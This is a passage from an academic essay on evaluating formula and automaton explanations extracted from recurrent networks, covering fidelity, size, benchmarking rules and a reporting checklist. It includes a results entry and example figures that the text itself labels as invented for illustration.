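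Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, give a longer list, the twelve "Co-12" properties. They also reviewed 312 papers that introduced a method of explanation and found that one in three supported it only with anecdotal evidence. Most of the properties have a counterpart for temporal explanations:

| Co-12 property | Counterpart for a formula or automaton |
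|---|---|
| Correctness, completeness | fidelity, and how much of the input space the query region covers |
| Consistency | agreement between explanations from repeated runs |
| Continuity | similar explanations for similar query regions |
| Contrastivity | changes to a word that would reverse the answer |
| Covariate complexity | the alphabet and what its symbols stand for |
| Compactness | number of nodes or states |
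| Composition | presentation as a formula, a diagram or English text |
| Confidence | PAC guarantee or interval |
| Context, controllability | the user's choice of query region |
| Coherence | agreement with what the user already believes |

Coherence, or agreement with what the user already believes, is a poor goal for someone looking for faults. An explanation showing that a network trained to recognize e-mail addresses accepts 25.net is valuable because it contradicts what the user believed. Nauta and colleagues warn against confusing coherence with correctness. They exclude running time because it doesn't directly affect the quality of an explanation, so a comparison has to take its rules for measuring running time from elsewhere.

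*EXCODER* (2026) applies several of these properties, including correctness, consistency and continuity, to explanations of time series that a program has first converted into discrete codes. These codes resemble the symbolic sequences that automata read, which suggests that the properties can be applied to automata too.

TS 6254, a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025), defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions, which is essentially fidelity. The definition contains no formula, test distribution or threshold, so two papers could both report behavioural accuracy and measure different things. The specification also defines "simulatability" as a person's ability to apply the given criteria mentally and arrive at the output. Greenman and colleagues measured something very similar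 when they asked readers whether a word satisfies a formula. Clause 7.4.2, on evaluating explanations, is also relevant to anyone who has to follow the specification.

### Criteria for benchmarks

For time and memory, the most detailed guidance comes from software verification. Beyer, Löwe and Wendler (2017), in *Reliable benchmarking*, set six requirements:

1. Measure and limit processor time and memory accurately, including those of any processes the tool starts.
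2. Stop all of these processes when a run ends.
3. Assign processor cores deliberately.
4. Keep each run's memory close to its cores.
5. Prevent the computer from moving memory to disk.
6. Isolate the runs from each other.

They also expect a paper to state the processor, memory size, resource limits, operating system, and versions of the tools and input files. They require the tools and inputs to be available to others, and recommend publishing the raw results too. In *Reliable Benchmarking*, Wendler, Beyer and Löwe (2026) point out that even tools that need no network connection or user input are hard to benchmark, because hardware and tools differ and benchmarks are often run in parallel.

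These rules don't fully cover extraction. Beyer and colleagues leave out programs that compute on graphics processors or communicate with other machines, and an extraction may do both if it queries a large network. Their advice on summarizing results is for results that are correct, wrong or inconclusive, so it doesn't cover the quality of an approximation, such as an explanation's 97% fidelity.

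Verification conferences such as CAV and TACAS also run artifact evaluations, in which reviewers install a paper's software and try to regenerate its results. Beyer and colleagues' article calls an experiment replicable if another team gets the same results on the same hardware and software. Beyer, Löwe and Wendler's later slides, *Reliable Benchmarking*, call this reproducibility and reserve replicability for a different team with a different setup. Because usage varies, it is safer to state who reran what. A successful rerun doesn't make a comparison fair. Someone might well rerun LEXR's code and get the automata's 44.7% fidelity on "no words" again without noticing how the program answered its membership queries.

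### The checklist

Each item below comes with a reason and a sentence that would satisfy it. The figures in these sentences are invented.

1. The network and its own accuracy, so that readers can separate the network's faults from the extraction's. "The LSTM has one layer of 50 units and classifies 97.1% of 5,000 new words as the rule requires."

2. The alphabet and any merging of symbols, because merging hides differences within a class. "The network reads single characters. We merged the ten digits and put a random digit in each query."

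3. The distribution and lengths of the test words, without which a fidelity score has no definite meaning. "We drew a length from 1 to 20 and then each symbol, all with equal probability."

4. Fidelity on accepted and rejected words separately, with intervals, since a rare answer can disappear in an overall score. "The formula agrees with the network on 188 of 200 accepted words (94%, 95% interval 90–97%)." Both methods should face the same test words, so that a reader can see where only one of them fails.

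5. The size measure and the permitted operators, because one formula can have several sizes. "Size is the number of nodes, with ¬, ∧, ∨, X, F, G and U as operators." The paper should print the explanation as well.

6. Queries, time, hardware and limits, so that others can estimate the cost on their own network. "The median run made 5,200 queries, including test words, and took 43 seconds of processor time on one core, with limits of 600 seconds and 8 GB." Ghosh and Neider name their processor, but it has 48 cores and their table is headed only "Time (s)", so processor time and elapsed time could differ greatly. They also print the times in their main table to two decimal places, from 0.28 to 381.67 seconds. Beyer and colleagues advise against this and recommend a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, the longest time would be 382 seconds, and the shortest would have a third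 decimal place.

7. The share of unfinished runs, because an average over the finished ones leaves out the hardest. "Three of 20 runs reached the limit. We list their last proposals separately."

8. The spread over repetitions, because each run draws different random words. "Sizes ranged from 5 to 9 nodes, and any two explanations agreed on at least 97% of the test words."

9. Trivial baselines. "Reject everything" shows how much fidelity costs nothing. The intended rule is another useful baseline, because the user already knows it. "On accepted words, the intended rule agrees with the network in 81% of cases and our formula in 94%."

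10. A tuned and minimized rival, because a badly adapted method is easy to beat. "We tried ten settings for each method on networks that don't appear in the results, and minimized every DFA." It also helps to include a query with a known answer. If the rival returns 81 states for a region that contains no words, the researchers should look for an error in their program before they publish.

11. All the queries and how the researchers chose them. "We wrote all 24 queries before the first extraction. For five of them, the correct answer is 'reject everything'."

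12. Code and raw outputs, so that others can recompute the scores with a different distribution or size measure. "The archive contains the networks, random seeds, test words and every extracted explanation."

13. Human evidence for any claim about readability. A paper without it can write, "We measured size and did not test whether people understand the formulas."

### An invented results entry

Everything in this entry is invented, including the network.

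The network is an LSTM with one layer of 50 units, trained on G(a → X b) over {a, b, c}. Its accuracy is 92% on the distribution below. The extraction uses the same three symbols.

We drew each word by choosing a length from 1 to 20 and then each symbol, all with equal probability. The network accepts 25% of these words. To measure fidelity, we drew new words until the network had accepted 1,000 and rejected 1,000.

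The query covers all words. We fixed it and 11 others before the first run, and the appendix gives the other 11 in the same form.

We ran each method 20 times with ε = δ = 0.05 on one processor core (the appendix gives the processor model), with limits of 600 seconds and 8 GB. Sizes and fidelities come from the first run unless we give a range.

*Methods.* We compared a learner that finds minimal formulas with the operators ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U against L\*, whose DFAs we minimized. Both used the same random tests, and we tried ten settings for each on networks outside the comparison.

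| Measure (invented) | Formula | Automaton | Reject everything | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, accepted words | 98.5% (97.5–99.1) | 99.3% (98.6–99.7) | 0% | 69.4% |
| Fidelity, rejected words | 99.7% (99.1–99.9) | 99.8% (99.3–99.9) | 100% | 99.9% |
| Fidelity, whole distribution | 99.4% | 99.7% | 75% | 92% |
| Range on accepted words, finished runs | 97.9–98.8% | 98.1–99.6% | | |
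| Size | 7 nodes | 11 states, 33 transitions | | |
| States of the smallest equivalent DFA | 3 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Range of those states, finished runs | 3–5 | 3–19 | | |
| Runs stopped at the limit | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | | |
| Median processor time, all runs | 140 s | 12 s | | |
| Median network queries | 1,100 | 1,500 | | |

*Formula.* G(a → ¬X ¬b), "every a is followed immediately by b unless it is the last symbol".

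The archive contains the code, the network, the test words and all 40 explanations, including the last proposals from the two stopped runs. We did not test readability.

The baselines make the entry easier to judge. Overall fidelity is 99.4%, about 7 percentage points above the intended rule's 92%, but on accepted words the difference is 29 points. Nearly all of that difference arises because the network wrongly accepts words that end in *a*.

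The automaton scored slightly higher than the formula on accepted words. Suppose the raw outputs show that only the formula got 13 of these words wrong, only the automaton got 5 wrong, and both got 2 wrong. If the two explanations were equally faithful, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 would occur about 10% of the time. The ranges over repeated runs also overlap, so the entry doesn't establish which method is more faithful.

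*The Truth, The Whole Truth, and Nothing But the Truth*, a guide to judging empirical evaluations, distinguishes unsound claims from claims described too poorly to check. This summary is meant to avoid both problems: "On this network and word distribution, the results of each method's first run agreed with the network on at least 98% of accepted and 99% of rejected words. The formula was equivalent to a smaller automaton than the one L\* produced, but L\* was faster and finished every run." The summary doesn't include claims that the formula is easier to understand or that the result holds for other networks.

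### Objections

Most items on the checklist take only a sentence about something the researchers already know, but repetitions and tuning take computing time. Ghosh and Neider's 66 queries, 250 repetitions and two methods make 33,000 runs. If every run had reached the 400-second limit, the experiments would have taken 153 days on a machine that did one run at a time. With 20 repetitions, they would have taken at most 12 days. The random error of each average would have been about 3.5 times as large, but a difference like that between 44.7% and 100% would have been almost as clear. A small group can therefore run fewer repetitions if it reports the spread. Ghosh and Neider could have calculated the spread from their 250 repetitions without any further runs.

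A more serious worry is that researchers will optimize whatever the checklist measures. Nauta and colleagues recommend including such metrics in training to make models both accurate and interpretable. But a learner that minimizes size already returns formulas that are short and needlessly hard to read, and TAYSIR's scoring rewarded a model that rejected every sequence. Fixed metrics do less harm if papers report them separately, because a gain in one then can't hide a loss in another. Printing the explanation also helps, because readers can see when a useless formula has a good score. Neither practice stops researchers from tuning their methods to a well-known set of networks, so a shared benchmark would need new networks from time to time.

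Some researchers would object that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps someone do a task, not by its size and fidelity. Nauta and colleagues describe a ranking by Doshi-Velez and Kim that supports this view, with tests with experts on a real task at the top, tests with lay people on simplified tasks below them, and measures such as size at the bottom. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most suitable once user studies have confirmed that people can interpret that kind of model. Studies so far have given little confirmation that people can interpret temporal formulas.

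This justifies withholding claims about readability, but not dropping fidelity. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who argue that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations, even when another explanation reflects the network better. The intended rule would probably do well in such a study, although it would reveal none of the network's faults. When users want to find faults, researchers can also measure an explanation's success without recruiting anyone, by counting how many different faults it leads to within a fixed time and confirming each one by running the network on a word.

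### A minimum and an extended set

A small paper can meet the minimum below with little extra computing. The extended set suits a paper that claims one formalism is generally better than the other.

| Demand | Minimum | Extended | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and alphabet | architecture, accuracy, symbols | several networks per rule | proposed |
| Test words | one stated distribution | also longer words and real inputs | proposed |
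| Fidelity | separate for accepted and rejected words, with intervals | also by word length | fidelity established, the rest proposed |
| Size | named count, operators, printed explanation | also a common scale | reporting size established, the rest proposed |
| Cost | time, hardware, limits, unfinished runs | also queries and time per stage | minimum established |
| Repetitions | five runs, all listed | 20 or more | proposed |
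| Baselines | "reject everything" and the intended rule | also other extraction methods | proposed |
| Rival | minimized, and checked on a query with a known answer | also tuned on separate networks | proposed |
| Queries | complete list | fixed before the first run | proposed |
| Materials | code and networks | also raw outputs and test words | established in verification |
| Usefulness | no claim of readability without evidence | reading task or count of confirmed faults | long-standing demand, seldom met |

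"Established" means that the 1995 criteria, the Co-12 properties or the benchmarking rules already include the item. Many of the proposed items are routine in other fields. Medical researchers, for example, report a test's results separately for people with and without the disease, for the same reason that a comparison should report results separately for accepted and rejected words.
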